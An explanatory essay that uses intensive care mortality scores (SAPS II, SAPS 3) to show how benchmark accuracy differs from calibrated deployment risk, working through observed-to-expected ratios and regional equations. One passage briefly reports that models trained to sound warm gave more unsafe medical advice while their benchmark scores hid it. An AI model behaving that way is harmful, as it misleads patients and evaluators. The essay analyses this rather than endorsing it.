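# Benchmark Scores and Calibrated Risk: What Intensive Care Scoring Shows About AI Evaluation

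## What is a severity score, and why compare it with an AI benchmark?

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients whose lives are in immediate danger, and some units have much higher death rates than others. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients in one unit die before leaving hospital, compared with 10 of every 100 in another. The first unit may give worse care, or it may take in sicker patients. We can't tell which from the death rates alone.

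A severity score is a tool for telling these explanations apart. Staff record facts about each patient around the time of admission, such as age, blood pressure, level of consciousness and existing diseases. A points table turns the facts into a number, and an equation turns the number into a probability of dying in hospital. Two of the best-known scores are versions of the Simplified Acute Physiology Score, SAPS II (1993) and SAPS 3 (2005). *Prognosis Prediction in Adult Intensive Care* (Liberski, Czajka and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAPS II uses 17 variables and SAPS 3 uses 20.

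Suppose an invented score uses only one item, whether a patient arrives as an emergency or after planned surgery, and that 30% of emergency patients die, compared with 5% of planned surgery patients. Emergencies make up 68 of every 100 patients in the first unit and 12 of every 100 in the second, so the score predicts 22 deaths per 100 patients in the first unit and 8 in the second. The observed deaths were 20 and 10. The difference in case mix, the make-up of each unit's patients, is therefore more than large enough to explain the gap in deaths. Dividing observed deaths by predicted deaths gives the observed-to-expected ratio, which intensive care papers usually call the standardised mortality ratio. It is 0.91 for the first unit and 1.25 for the second, so the first unit looks better after accounting for case mix, even though its death rate is twice as high.

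Adjusting for case mix can reverse a comparison between hospitals. *Hospital mortality of adults admitted to Intensive Care Units* (Capuzzo, Volta and colleagues, 2014) compared European hospitals that had an intermediate care unit, a step between intensive care and an ordinary ward, with hospitals that had none. In the raw figures, ICU patients died more often in hospitals with such a unit, but after adjustment for case mix they died less often. The paper calls such adjustment "problematical but necessary". The difficulty is that it can only account for differences that somebody measured.

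The 30% and the 5% in the invented score come from a reference population, the past patients whose outcomes the developers used to fit the equation. *What every intensivist should know about prognostic scoring systems and risk-adjusted mortality* (Keegan and Soares, 2016) reports that the SAPS 3 reference population was 16,784 patients who entered 303 ICUs during two months of 2002. A ratio below 1 therefore suggests a better result than the reference units would have had. *Performance of the SAPS 3 admission score*, a study of one Philippine hospital, interprets the ratio this way. The ratio does not show whether the care was good by today's standards.

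Besides comparing units, a score can estimate the risk of death for a group of patients rather than for one patient. In *How to use intensive care unit scoring systems*, Moralez, Amado and colleagues (2025) advise reading a predicted mortality of x% as a statement about 100 patients with the same characteristics, of whom about x will probably die. Keegan and Soares give the example of 1,000 patients with a predicted mortality of 90%. On average 100 of them survive, as the prediction implies, but the score cannot identify them in advance.

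### Right ranking, wrong risk

A score can do well or badly at two separate things, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well it ranks patients who die above patients who survive. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match outcomes in a stated population. If a score is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% will die.

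Ten imaginary patients make the difference visible. The third column of the table halves every risk in the second.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Halved risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | died |
| B | 70% | 35% | died |
| C | 50% | 25% | survived |
| D | 40% | 20% | died |
| E | 20% | 10% | survived |
| F | 15% | 7.5% | survived |
| G | 10% | 5% | survived |
| H | 8% | 4% | survived |
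| I | 5% | 2.5% | survived |
| J | 2% | 1% | survived |

Three deaths and seven survivors make 21 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. In 20 of them, the patient who died had the higher predicted risk, so the AUC is 20/21, or about 0.95. The exception is D, who died but had a lower predicted risk than C, who lived. Halving every predicted risk doesn't change the order of any pair, so the AUC stays at 0.95. But the expected number of deaths, which is the sum of the predicted risks, falls from 3 to 1.5, so the ratio of observed to expected deaths rises from 1.0 to 2.0.

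Ten patients are far too few to establish calibration. But if the same pattern held among 1,000 patients, 300 would die where the halved score predicted 150, and the AUC would not show the error. Any change that preserves the order of patients leaves the AUC the same. *Severity of illness and organ dysfunction scoring systems in pediatric critical care* notes that converting points to a probability does not change the ranking.

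The opposite failure occurs if all ten patients are given a risk of 30%. The expected number of deaths is 3, which is correct, and exactly 30% of the patients with a predicted risk of 30% die. But the score no longer separates A from J, and its AUC is 0.5.

Real scores often fail in the first way. Nyambod, Wagoh and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment Limitation and Risk-Adjusted Mortality Benchmarking in 190 Intensive Care Units*, examined 136,236 US admissions from 2014 and 2015 using APACHE IVa, an alternative to the SAPS scores. The score ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.866, but its probabilities were too high across the whole range of risk. It predicted that 11.8% of patients would die, and 8.9% did, giving a ratio of observed to predicted deaths of 0.75.

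Errors of this size change treatment decisions. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two formulas for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, tested on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. NICE Framingham ranked patients slightly better, with an AUC of 0.776 against 0.771 for QRISK2-2011, but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and Framingham would select 206. A health service that chose the formula with the higher AUC would therefore have selected nearly twice as many men for treatment.

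### A test score read as a failure rate

AI developers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. An aggregate benchmark score combines the results into one number. Suppose a system scores 90%, and a law firm considering buying it concludes that it will get one in ten of the firm's own requests wrong. The firm has moved from using the score to compare systems on a common test to using it to state the risk in one particular deployment.

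The firm also has less evidence for that inference than a doctor has. The SAPS equations are based on recorded deaths, while the firm got its 10% by subtracting 90 from 100, and nobody has checked that figure against failures in legal work.

Newspaper coverage in 2026 included this kind of reading. The start-up Oumi had tested Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that appear above search results, and found them accurate about nine times in ten. According to the technology site The Decoder, the test used 4,326 searches with questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. It found 85% of answers correct in an October round and 91% in February, after Google had upgraded the underlying model. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) estimates that, with Google handling more than 5 trillion searches a year, an error rate of about one in ten would mean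 tens of millions of wrong answers every hour.

Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and a tenth of that is 57 million. This estimate assumes that every search produces an overview, and that overviews are wrong as often in ordinary use as they are on SimpleQA questions. The first assumption is false, since *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found overviews on 13.7% of 55,393 trending queries, and on 64.7% of those in question form. At 13.7%, the estimate drops to about 8 million wrong answers an hour, which is still rough because trending queries are not a fair sample of all searches. The error rate in ordinary use could also be higher or lower than on SimpleQA. Google said that the study had "serious holes".

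The 91% is still a reasonable measure of the share of correct answers on a particular set of questions, but it becomes misleading when someone treats it as a probability for a different set. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail proportions. They warn against presenting these proportions as probabilities of unsafe behaviour and recommend plainer terms such as "empirical rate".

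Designers of safety tests often choose difficult or adversarial prompts, so a model that fails many of them may still fail very rarely in daily use. Benchmark scores can also understate risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

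Intensive care seems to have a separate score for each of these two jobs. According to a common description, SAPS II is for benchmarking, so users should compare groups of patients by its predicted mortality but not take that figure literally. On this account, users calibrate SAPS 3 to known deaths in a particular patient group so that it gives a realistic risk. If the same distinction held for AI, an ordinary benchmark score would resemble SAPS II, and the law firm would need an equivalent of SAPS 3.

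The idea is at least coherent, since a score that halved every patient's predicted risk would double every unit's observed-to-expected ratio without changing the order of the units. But there is reason to doubt that the real scores can be separated so clearly, because both give a probability of dying in hospital, and Liberski and colleagues count both among the models built mainly for comparing cohorts. The claim needs testing before it can support any lesson about AI. Poncet, Perneger and colleagues (2017) provide evidence for such a test in *Determinants of the calibration of SAPS II and SAPS 3 mortality scores*, where they applied both scores to patients in 120 European ICUs.

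### Two meanings of calibration in AI

In AI research, "calibration" often refers to the confidence a model states in its own answers, rather than to a risk estimate for a deployment. A model is calibrated in this sense if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can achieve this trivially by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. This is like the example of the ten patients who all receive a risk of 30%, because the stated confidence is right on average but useless for finding the wrong answers.

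ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked each for an answer and a probability of being right. They scored the replies by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so that lower is better. Their headline finding is that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. That rests on very little, since its score and that of the winner, Claude Opus 4.6, both round to 0.103. A stronger result is that five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score that a model would expect from guessing at random among the four options and stating 25% every time.

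The law firm's question is about the evaluator's estimate of how often the system will fail there, and whether that estimate matches what happens. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this "rate calibration", meaning how close the predicted frequency of a behaviour is to its frequency after release. Rate calibration is the closer match to calibration in intensive care.

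Either kind of calibration can exist without the other. A system might get 95% of routine requests right and 45% of hard ones. On a test of 90 routine items and 10 hard ones, it would score 90%. The law firm sends it equal numbers of routine and hard requests, so it gets 70% right there. If the system states 95% confidence on every routine request and 45% on every hard one, its confidence is calibrated on the test and in the firm. But the evaluator who predicted a 10% failure rate is wrong by a factor of three, because the case mix changed. If the system instead states 99% confidence on every request, and the firm's requests have the same mix as the test, the system is badly overconfident but the evaluator's 10% is correct.

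## Do SAPS II and SAPS 3 really divide into a benchmarking score and a calibrated one?

According to encyclopedia articles that divide the scores this way, users who calibrate SAPS 3 can choose the definition of death, such as death within 30 days. The supposed drawback is that two groups of patients are hard to compare if their scores were calibrated differently.

The examples in these articles don't fit the division. The articles suggest using SAPS 3 to ask whether a hospital improved its care between 2004 and 2005, and whether hospital A's patients would have had a lower mortality in hospital B. Both questions are comparisons, which would belong to SAPS II under the division. The papers that introduced the two scores show more clearly what the developers wanted from them.

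### SAPS II was a risk estimate from the start

Le Gall, Lemeshow and Saulnier (1993), in *A new Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS II)*, set out to develop a score and a way to convert it into a probability of dying in hospital. Their data covered 13,152 consecutive patients in 137 ICUs in 12 countries. Moreno (1997), in *Performance of the ICU*, counts 110 hospitals in Europe and 27 in North America. According to ClinCalc's *SAPS II Calculator*, the data cover 30 September to 27 December 1991. The developers excluded patients under 18 and all burns, coronary care and heart surgery patients.

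The 17 variables are 12 physiological measurements, age, the type of admission and three chronic diseases (AIDS, metastatic cancer and cancers of the blood). Each measurement adds points according to its worst value in the patient's first 24 hours in the unit, and the total score ranges from 0 to 163. Doctors do not have to name a main diagnosis, as they do for the rival scores APACHE II and APACHE III. Moreno points out that choosing a single diagnosis is sometimes difficult or impossible in intensive care.

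Two formulas then turn the points into a probability:

logit = −7.7631 + 0.0737 × score + 0.9971 × ln(score + 1)

probability of death = e^logit / (1 + e^logit)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of death, and "ln" means the natural logarithm. The second formula converts the logit into a probability between 0 and 1. The curve is S-shaped, so the same number of points changes the predicted risk more in the middle of the scale than at the ends. Going from 0 to 10 points raises the risk from 0.04% to about 1%, while going from 40 to 50 raises it from 25% to 46%.

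Le Gall, Lemeshow and Saulnier fitted the model on a random 65% of the patients and validated it on the other 35%. The AUC was 0.88 in the fitting sample and 0.86 in the validation sample. They also ran a goodness-of-fit test. Such tests usually group patients by predicted risk and compare observed with expected deaths in each group. A P value below 0.05 would have meant gaps too large to put down to chance. The P values were 0.883 for the fitting sample and 0.104 for the validation sample, so the test found no clear misfit in either.

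SAPS II was therefore reasonably well calibrated when it appeared, at least for patients in those units in those three months. The validation could not show how well the equation would work elsewhere or later, because the validation patients came from the same units and period as the patients used to develop it. The developers described their result both as "an estimate of the risk of death" and as a starting point for evaluating the efficiency of intensive care units.

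The exclusions matter to anyone who judges a unit by its SAPS II predictions. Moreno cites a study of general ICUs, EURICUS-I, in which the exclusions by diagnosis alone removed 23.1% of patients. The share ranged from 0% to 62.2% across individual units, so for some units the predictions covered only a minority of patients.

### SAPS 3 separates the patient from the unit

Moreno, Metnitz and colleagues (2005) developed *SAPS 3* to update SAPS II, whose reference patients came from the early 1990s and only from Europe and North America. Since then, both treatments and the diseases that bring people into intensive care had changed. Le Gall worked on both scores.

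The SAPS 3 project recruited units in 35 countries. Its reference population of 16,784 patients is more varied than that of SAPS II, but it is not a representative sample of the world's patients. The project included no African country, as van der Merwe, Kapp and colleagues (2020) point out in *The SAPS 3 score as a predictor of hospital mortality*. The developers also had to leave out 2,540 patients, about 13% of those otherwise eligible, because they had no record of whether these patients left hospital alive.

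SAPS 3 has 20 variables in three groups called boxes. Box I covers what staff know about the patient from before admission, such as age, chronic diseases and days already spent in hospital. Box II covers the circumstances of admission, including the reason for it, any surgery and any infection. Box III holds ten physiological measurements from within an hour before or after admission. Box II accounts for 22.5% of the model's explanatory power and Box III for 27.5%. The other half comes from Box I, which covers facts that were settled before the unit could do anything for the patient.

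The probability comes from an equation that Moreno and colleagues fitted to the whole sample, usually called the global equation:

logit = −32.6659 + 7.3068 × ln(score + 20.5958)

SAPS 3 uses the same formula as SAPS II to convert the logit into a probability. Taking the logarithm of the score reduces the influence of extreme values. The AUC was 0.848, and two versions of the goodness-of-fit test showed no clear misfit (P = 0.39 and P = 0.16). The developers built the model five times, each time on four fifths of the patients, and tested it on the remaining fifth. They then repeated this with whole units held back instead of individual patients.

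The popular division between SAPS II and SAPS 3 may come from one step in the fitting of SAPS 3. Suppose that units with poor care treat many patients with cirrhosis. An ordinary regression would attribute some of the deaths caused by poor care to cirrhosis and give the disease too many points. Moreno and colleagues used a multilevel model, which allows each unit its own baseline death rate, so the points depend more on differences between patients and less on which unit treated them. They describe SAPS 3 as separating the evaluation of the patient from the evaluation of the unit. Both evaluations belong to SAPS 3, but a reader could easily mistake this for a division between SAPS II and SAPS 3.

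The main SAPS 3 model predicts whether a patient will leave hospital alive, just as SAPS II does, and anyone can use the published equation without calibrating it. The idea that users choose their own definition of death does have some basis too, because the developers define the output as the probability of death "during a certain period of time", which leaves room for other versions.

### One patient, two predictions

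A hypothetical 66-year-old with pneumonia comes to the ICU from the emergency room. On admission, heart rate is 125, white-cell count is 16 billion per litre, and all other measurements score no points. Over the next day the patient gets worse. Systolic blood pressure falls to 90, the day's urine output is only 0.8 litres, serum urea rises to 12 mmol/L and bicarbonate falls to 18 mmol/L.

The points below come from the scoring tables in Jahn, Rekowski and colleagues (2019), *The predictive performance of SAPS 2 and SAPS 3*. According to the official SAPS 3 score sheet, every patient starts with 16 points to prevent negative scores.

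| Fact about the patient | SAPS 3 points | SAPS II points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting offset | 16 | none |
| Age 66 | 9 | 12 |
| Came from the emergency room | 5 | not used |
| Unplanned admission without surgery | 8 | 6 |
| Respiratory infection | 5 | not used |
| Heart rate 125 | 5 | 4 |
| White-cell count 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Blood pressure falls to 90 | too late to count | 5 |
| Low urine output | not used | 4 |
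| Urea rises to 12 | not used | 6 |
| Bicarbonate falls to 18 | not used | 3 |
| **Total** | **50** | **40** |

For SAPS II, the logit is −7.7631 + 2.948 + 3.703 = −1.112, which gives a probability of death of about 25%. For SAPS 3, a score of 50 gives a logit of −32.6659 + 31.105 = −1.561 and a probability of about 17%. That score is typical, since the mean in the reference population was 49.9.

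The SAPS 3 prediction uses data only up to an hour after admission, while the SAPS II prediction uses data from the whole first day. If the patient had remained stable, the SAPS II score would have been 22 and the predicted risk less than 5%. The patient's decline over the first day multiplied the predicted risk by five, and the score doesn't show whether the pneumonia or slow treatment caused the decline. A unit that lets patients deteriorate on the first day will therefore have a higher predicted mortality, which makes its observed deaths look better by comparison.

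For this reason, Moreno and colleagues consider the shorter window a major advantage of SAPS 3. They accept some drawbacks, including a probable small loss in ranking ability, more missing measurements and more sensitivity to the exact moment of admission. On this point SAPS 3 is arguably the better design for benchmarking, contrary to the popular account.

The predictions also rest on different reference populations, neither specific to this patient's hospital. The 25% is based on care in the SAPS II units in 1991, and the 17% on care in the SAPS 3 units in 2002.

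### A global or a regional reference line

SAPS 3 does offer something that SAPS II originally lacked. Besides the global equation, Moreno and colleagues published one for each of seven regions, so that a unit can choose the patients against whom it measures itself. The points stay the same, and only the equation that turns them into a probability changes. For Central and Western Europe, the equation is:

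logit = −36.0877 + 7.9867 × ln(score + 22.2655)

The imaginary patient's 50 points now give a logit of −1.902 and a risk of 13%, compared with 17% under the global equation. The table shows what each equation gives for a score of 50 and for a much sicker patient with a score of 80. The last column gives the ratio of observed deaths to those the global equation predicted for the region's patients.

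| Equation | Risk at score 50 | Risk at score 80 | Observed-to-expected ratio on the global equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 17% | 74% | 1.00 |
| Central and Western Europe | 13% | 71% | 0.84 |
| North America | 17% | 61% | 0.91 |
| Australasia | 16% | 69% | 0.92 |
| Northern Europe | 15% | 73% | 0.96 |
| Southern Europe and Mediterranean | 19% | 72% | 1.02 |
| Eastern Europe | 17% | 85% | 1.09 |
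| Central and South America | 24% | 86% | 1.30 |

A regional equation changes the predicted risk by different proportions at different scores. The North American equation matches the global one at a score of 50, but its predicted risk is 13 percentage points lower at a score of 80. Relatively few patients score that high, so the figures at 80 are less certain than those at 50.

The global ratio is 1.00 because fitting an equation of this type makes total expected deaths match total observed deaths in the same patients, so it is not evidence that the equation works. The seven regional equations have ratios of exactly 1.00 in their own regions for the same reason. The last column shows that an equation can match the total for the whole sample and still underpredict deaths in Central and South America by nearly a quarter. Ratios for individual countries ranged from 0.68 to 2.05. The country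 with the highest ratio had about twice as many deaths as the global equation predicted, although its 95% confidence interval was wide (1.27 to 2.82).

The choice of equation changes what a unit's result means, because each equation compares the unit with a different reference group. Suppose a unit in Central or Western Europe treats 100 patients who all score 50, and 15 of them die. The global equation predicts 17.3 deaths, so the ratio of observed to predicted deaths is 0.86 and the unit did better than the worldwide reference units would have done. The regional equation predicts 13.0 deaths, so the ratio is 1.15 and the unit did worse than its neighbours would have done.

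Suppose a South American unit has 100 patients with the same score, and 20 die. Its ratio on the global equation is 1.15, worse than the European unit's 0.86. With regional equations, the South American unit's ratio is 0.82 and the European unit's is 1.15, so their order reverses even though more of the South American patients died. Regional ratios compare each unit with its own region, so they are unsuitable for ranking units across regions.

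A unit therefore has a reason to choose the regional equation if it wants to know its patients' risk, and the global one if it wants a worldwide comparison. Moreno and colleagues add that a unit should not change its reference population merely because it dislikes the resulting ratio. They also allow for equations for single countries. The encyclopedia articles are probably referring to this choice when they describe SAPS 3 as a score that needs calibration and loses comparability. But the choice is between two equations for the same score, and the developers intended both for comparing units. The trade journal *ICU Management & Practice* (2006) described the regional equations as a way to allow comparisons "at both general and regional levels".

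A regional equation can still be wrong for a particular country. In 22 Austrian units in 2006 and 2007, the global equation and the one for Central and Western Europe both overestimated mortality at every level of severity.

### Which score gives the more accurate risk?

The SAPS 3 investigators ran the original SAPS II equation on their own 16,784 patients before building the new score. SAPS II still ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.83, but its predicted probabilities no longer matched actual death rates. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths was 1.08 overall, 0.86 in Central and Western Europe, and 1.32 in Central and South America. In four of the seven regions, it differed from 1 by more than chance would explain.

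This is weaker evidence for SAPS 3 than it looks, because the gap between the two regions was just as large with the new score. On the same patients, the SAPS 3 global equation had a ratio of 0.84 in Central and Western Europe and 1.30 in Central and South America. Fitting SAPS 3 to these patients guaranteed that it would correct the overall level of risk, but it did not explain why patients with similar scores died more often in some parts of the world than in others. The investigators suggested differences in resources, medical care and ways of life.

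A fairer comparison requires patients whose data were not used to develop either score. Poncet and colleagues studied 5,266 such patients, who entered intensive care in 120 units across 17 European countries during four-week periods in November 2011 or February 2012. Of them, 22.7% died in hospital. Both scores predicted too many deaths. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths was 0.75 for SAPS II (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.79) and 0.91 for SAPS 3 (0.86 to 0.96).

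SAPS 3 came closer, but it had two advantages. Its reference patients were about ten years more recent, and Poncet and colleagues used its regional equations while leaving SAPS II with its original one, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the score itself. The Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted risk and outcome, was almost the same for both, at 0.132 for SAPS II and 0.131 for SAPS 3. Giving every patient the average risk would have scored 0.175.

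The errors were concentrated in particular groups. SAPS II overestimated risk by less than 4 percentage points for patients with a predicted risk up to 20%, but by about 25 points for those with a predicted risk of around 75%. SAPS 3 never overestimated risk by more than 13 points. Among patients who entered intensive care only for observation, the ratio of observed to predicted deaths was 0.44 for SAPS II and 0.68 for SAPS 3. SAPS 3 was close for patients with cardiovascular problems, with a ratio of 0.94.

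Some of the point values in SAPS II had become outdated. When Poncet and colleagues re-estimated them, the points for AIDS fell from 17 to 9, which they attributed to effective HIV treatment. The points for the most severe level of coma fell from 26 to 16, possibly because staff sometimes give sedated patients the worst coma score instead of estimating, as they should, how the patient would respond without sedation.

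In countries that spent less than 8% of national income on health, SAPS II was better calibrated than SAPS 3, with a ratio of 1.00 compared with 1.19. In countries that spent more than 10%, the ratios were 0.66 for SAPS II and 0.78 for SAPS 3. Poncet and colleagues suggest that scarce resources may keep mortality in the lower-spending countries closer to its level 25 years earlier, when the SAPS II developers collected their data. If so, SAPS II was well calibrated in those countries because conditions there were still similar to those of its reference population.

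Individual units also differed. Some variation was inevitable because the typical unit contributed only 32 patients. To estimate how much, Poncet and colleagues randomly reassigned patients to units 1,000 times and measured the spread of the units' ratios each time. For both scores, the real ratios varied more than chance could explain (P < 0.001). Health spending and a few other characteristics were associated with the differences but left much of the variation unexplained. An equation that was right for Europe as a whole would still have been wrong for many of these units. The units had volunteered, so they may not be typical of European intensive care.

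### Two hospitals with opposite results

Two studies of intermediate care units show how much the answer depends on the patients. Neither SAPS II nor SAPS 3 was developed in such units, so both studies tested the scores outside their original setting.

Lucena, Alegre and colleagues (2013), in *Performance of SAPS II and SAPS 3 in Intermediate Care*, followed 607 patients in a nine-bed unit in Pamplona, Spain, from 2006 to 2012, of whom 20.1% died in hospital. SAPS II predicted 22.9%, an observed-to-predicted ratio of 0.87, while SAPS 3, with the global equation, predicted 35.6%, a ratio of 0.56. SAPS 3 came closer when Jahn and colleagues studied 305 patients in a unit at the University Hospital Essen in Germany, in 2014 and 2015. There 30.2% died, while SAPS II predicted 17.4%, a ratio of 1.74, and SAPS 3 predicted 29.9%, a ratio of 1.01.

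A hospital that wanted realistic risks would have chosen SAPS II after reading only the Spanish study and SAPS 3 after reading only the German one. The scores differed much less in how well they ranked patients. The AUCs in Pamplona were 0.76 for SAPS II and 0.75 for SAPS 3. In Essen they were 0.71 and 0.77, which was not a statistically significant difference. Lucena and colleagues conclude that SAPS II had better "discrimination in terms of SMR", their abbreviation for the observed-to-expected ratio, but the difference in their ratios is one of calibration.

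Case mix explains part of the German result. The Essen unit specialised in liver and kidney disease, and 22% of its patients had cirrhosis. SAPS 3 gives points for cirrhosis and for liver failure, while SAPS II does not count either directly. Of the 50 patients with liver failure, 31 died, 2.59 times as many as SAPS II predicted and 1.20 times as many as SAPS 3 predicted. Both scores also predicted too few deaths among the 43 patients with sepsis, where deaths were 3.57 times the SAPS II prediction and 1.58 times the SAPS 3 prediction. Jahn and colleagues also report that SAPS II did better than SAPS 3 in an earlier study at the same hospital, of intensive care patients with mainly heart and circulatory disease.

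Case mix, as the scores measure it, cannot explain the difference between the two hospitals. The Pamplona patients were sicker on both scores, with a mean SAPS 3 of 58.4 compared with 55.4 in Essen, and a mean SAPS II of 36.6 compared with 31.4. Yet a smaller share of them died. Jahn and colleagues mention staffing as a possible reason, since Pamplona had one nurse for every three patients and Essen one for every four. With one unit in each country, the study cannot separate the effect of staffing from that of everything else that differed.

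The two hospitals may have used the same equation. Jahn and colleagues state that they used the regional one for Northern Europe, but their figures fit the global equation better. They report a median score of 55 and a median predicted risk of 26%. At 55 points, the global equation gives 26% and the Northern European one gives 24%. Their quartiles also match the global equation. If both hospitals used it, its predictions were almost exactly right in one and nearly twice the observed deaths in the other.

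The goodness-of-fit tests in these studies are misleading. Lucena and colleagues report that SAPS 3 passed, with P = 0.851 and a test statistic of 4.07. That result can't come from the published equation, which predicted about 216 deaths when 122 patients died. An error of that size would push the statistic above 60. The most likely explanation is that the software refitted the link between score and risk to the Pamplona patients before running the test. The same problem appears in Essen, where SAPS II passed with P = 0.876 although it predicted about 53 deaths and 92 patients died. Jahn and colleagues distrusted this test and relied on a calibration plot, which showed that SAPS II fitted poorly.

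### What is left of the division?

The popular account is right about two practical rules, but each applies to both SAPS II and SAPS 3. Anyone who wants a realistic risk for a group of patients has to check the equation against deaths in that group, and comparing units requires applying the same equation to all of them. Researchers can refit either score to a new population, and have done so with SAPS II.

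Benchmarking needs realistic probabilities because the observed-to-expected ratio depends on them, so the account is wrong to suggest otherwise. Le Gall and colleagues (2005) called the available prediction models outdated and worked on improving the mortality predictions of SAPS II to get better ratios for benchmarking. The systematic review *Evaluation of simplified acute physiology score 3 performance* describes the regional SAPS 3 equations as, in theory, an improvement for benchmarking. How much an error in the probabilities distorts a comparison depends on the error, not on whether the score is SAPS II or SAPS 3.

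SAPS II and SAPS 3 both predict death in hospital, and intensive care researchers use both to compare units. The useful distinctions are between predicting death and comparing units, and between equations that have and haven't been checked on the patients in question. A SAPS II equation that a hospital has recently tested against deaths among its own patients is a better guide to their risk than a SAPS 3 equation it has never tested.

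## Can a score with wrong probabilities still compare intensive care units fairly?

A score that overestimates every unit's deaths by the same factor still ranks the units correctly. Suppose an accurate score predicts 20 deaths in one unit and 40 in another, and the units actually have 18 and 48. Their ratios of observed to expected deaths are 0.9 and 1.2. A score that predicts 50% more deaths, 30 and 60, gives ratios of 0.6 and 0.8. The second unit's ratio is still a third higher than the first's, because the overestimate cancels out.

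But a ratio of 1 no longer means that a unit had as many deaths as an accurate score would predict. The second unit had 20% more deaths than that, yet its ratio of 0.8 makes it look good. In ICU Management & Practice (2015), representatives of the Finnish and Norwegian benchmarking programmes warn that old models will probably give most units low ratios, and that nobody should take this as evidence of perfection.

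Data from 40 Dutch ICUs suggest that recalibration often changes rankings very little. *The impact of different prognostic models and their customization on institutional comparison* (2007) ranked the units by their ratios for 86,427 patients, using SAPS II, APACHE II and MPM24 II. It also compared each model with a recalibrated version. The median change in rank was never more than three places, and the two versions agreed on which units were outliers. Switching models had a larger effect. For half of the units, at least one pair of models gave significantly different ranks, 2 to 19 places apart. The three models use different facts about patients, and recalibration does not change which facts a model uses.

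Some registries knowingly use predictions that don't match the outcome they count. *Using the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Common Data Model*, a benchmarking project across several ICU registries, divided deaths in the ICU by the deaths APACHE II predicted. APACHE II predicts death at any time in the hospital stay, but one of the datasets did not routinely include deaths after the ICU. The predictions therefore cover some deaths that the count leaves out, which lowers every ratio. The comparison is still fair if the same share of deaths happens after the ICU everywhere. If not, it favours units that move dying patients to an ordinary ward.

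### Comparing resource use

Some comparisons need only the ranking of patients. *Effect of mortality prediction models on resource use benchmarking of intensive care* (Moser, Raj and colleagues, 2024) compared the resources that 21 ICUs in Finland, Estonia and Switzerland used per surviving patient, adjusting for how ill the patients were. The study covered 68,914 admissions from 2015 to 2017 and did the calculation twice, once with the original SAPS II and once with a newer model built on data from the same group of units.

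Moser and colleagues sorted all patients by predicted risk into ten groups of roughly equal size and calculated the average resource use per survivor in each group. To get a unit's expected resource use, they multiplied its number of survivors in each group by that group's average and added up the ten results. They then divided the unit's actual use by its expected use. A ratio above 1 meant that the unit used more than average for similar patients. They measured resource use in two ways, as days in the ICU and as points on a scale of how much treatment staff gave.

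SAPS II greatly overestimated these patients' risk of death. Multiplying the number of patients in each group by their average predicted risk and adding the results gives about 15,200 expected deaths, but 6,882 patients died, a ratio of actual to expected deaths of 0.45. The same calculation for the newer model gives about 6,700 expected deaths. Yet the resource ratios from the two models were "practically identical". The table uses five of the ten groups to show why.

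| Risk group | Deaths predicted by SAPS II | Actual deaths in that group | ICU days per survivor, sorted by SAPS II | ICU days per survivor, sorted by the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 1.3% | 0.2% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Fifth | 10.1% | 3.0% | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Eighth | 32.4% | 12.1% | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Ninth | 52.1% | 23.5% | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| Highest tenth | 81.0% | 49.2% | 10.0 | 10.6 |

This method uses the predicted risk only to assign patients to groups, so halving every SAPS II prediction would leave each patient in the same group and each unit with the same ratio. The two models don't sort patients identically, so close agreement between them was not guaranteed. Their agreement shows that they sorted these patients in much the same way.

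The statistical evidence for individual units is a little weaker than "practically identical" suggests. Moser and colleagues tested whether the two sets of ratios had different distributions and found no sign of it (P > 0.70), but such a test would not detect two units exchanging ranks. However, the differences to be detected are large. Takala (2022), the earlier study that supplied the data, found that resource ratios differed more than threefold between some units.

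Moser and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to mortality. They advise using a well-calibrated model when a programme reports mortality ratios alongside resource ratios. For resource comparisons, they advise using SAPS II only if no updated model is available. They also expect the two models to agree less in units with an unusual case mix.

### When the error depends on the risk

A mortality ratio uses the probabilities themselves, so an error that is larger for some patients than for others can make equally good units look different. Suppose a score is right about patients with a 10% risk of dying but gives 75% to patients whose true risk is 50%. One unit treats 100 of the lower-risk patients. The score predicts 10 deaths and 10 patients die, so the ratio is 1.0. Another unit treats 100 of the higher-risk patients. The score predicts 75 deaths and 50 patients die, so the ratio is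 0.67. The second unit seems to have prevented a third of the expected deaths, although the two units give equally good care.

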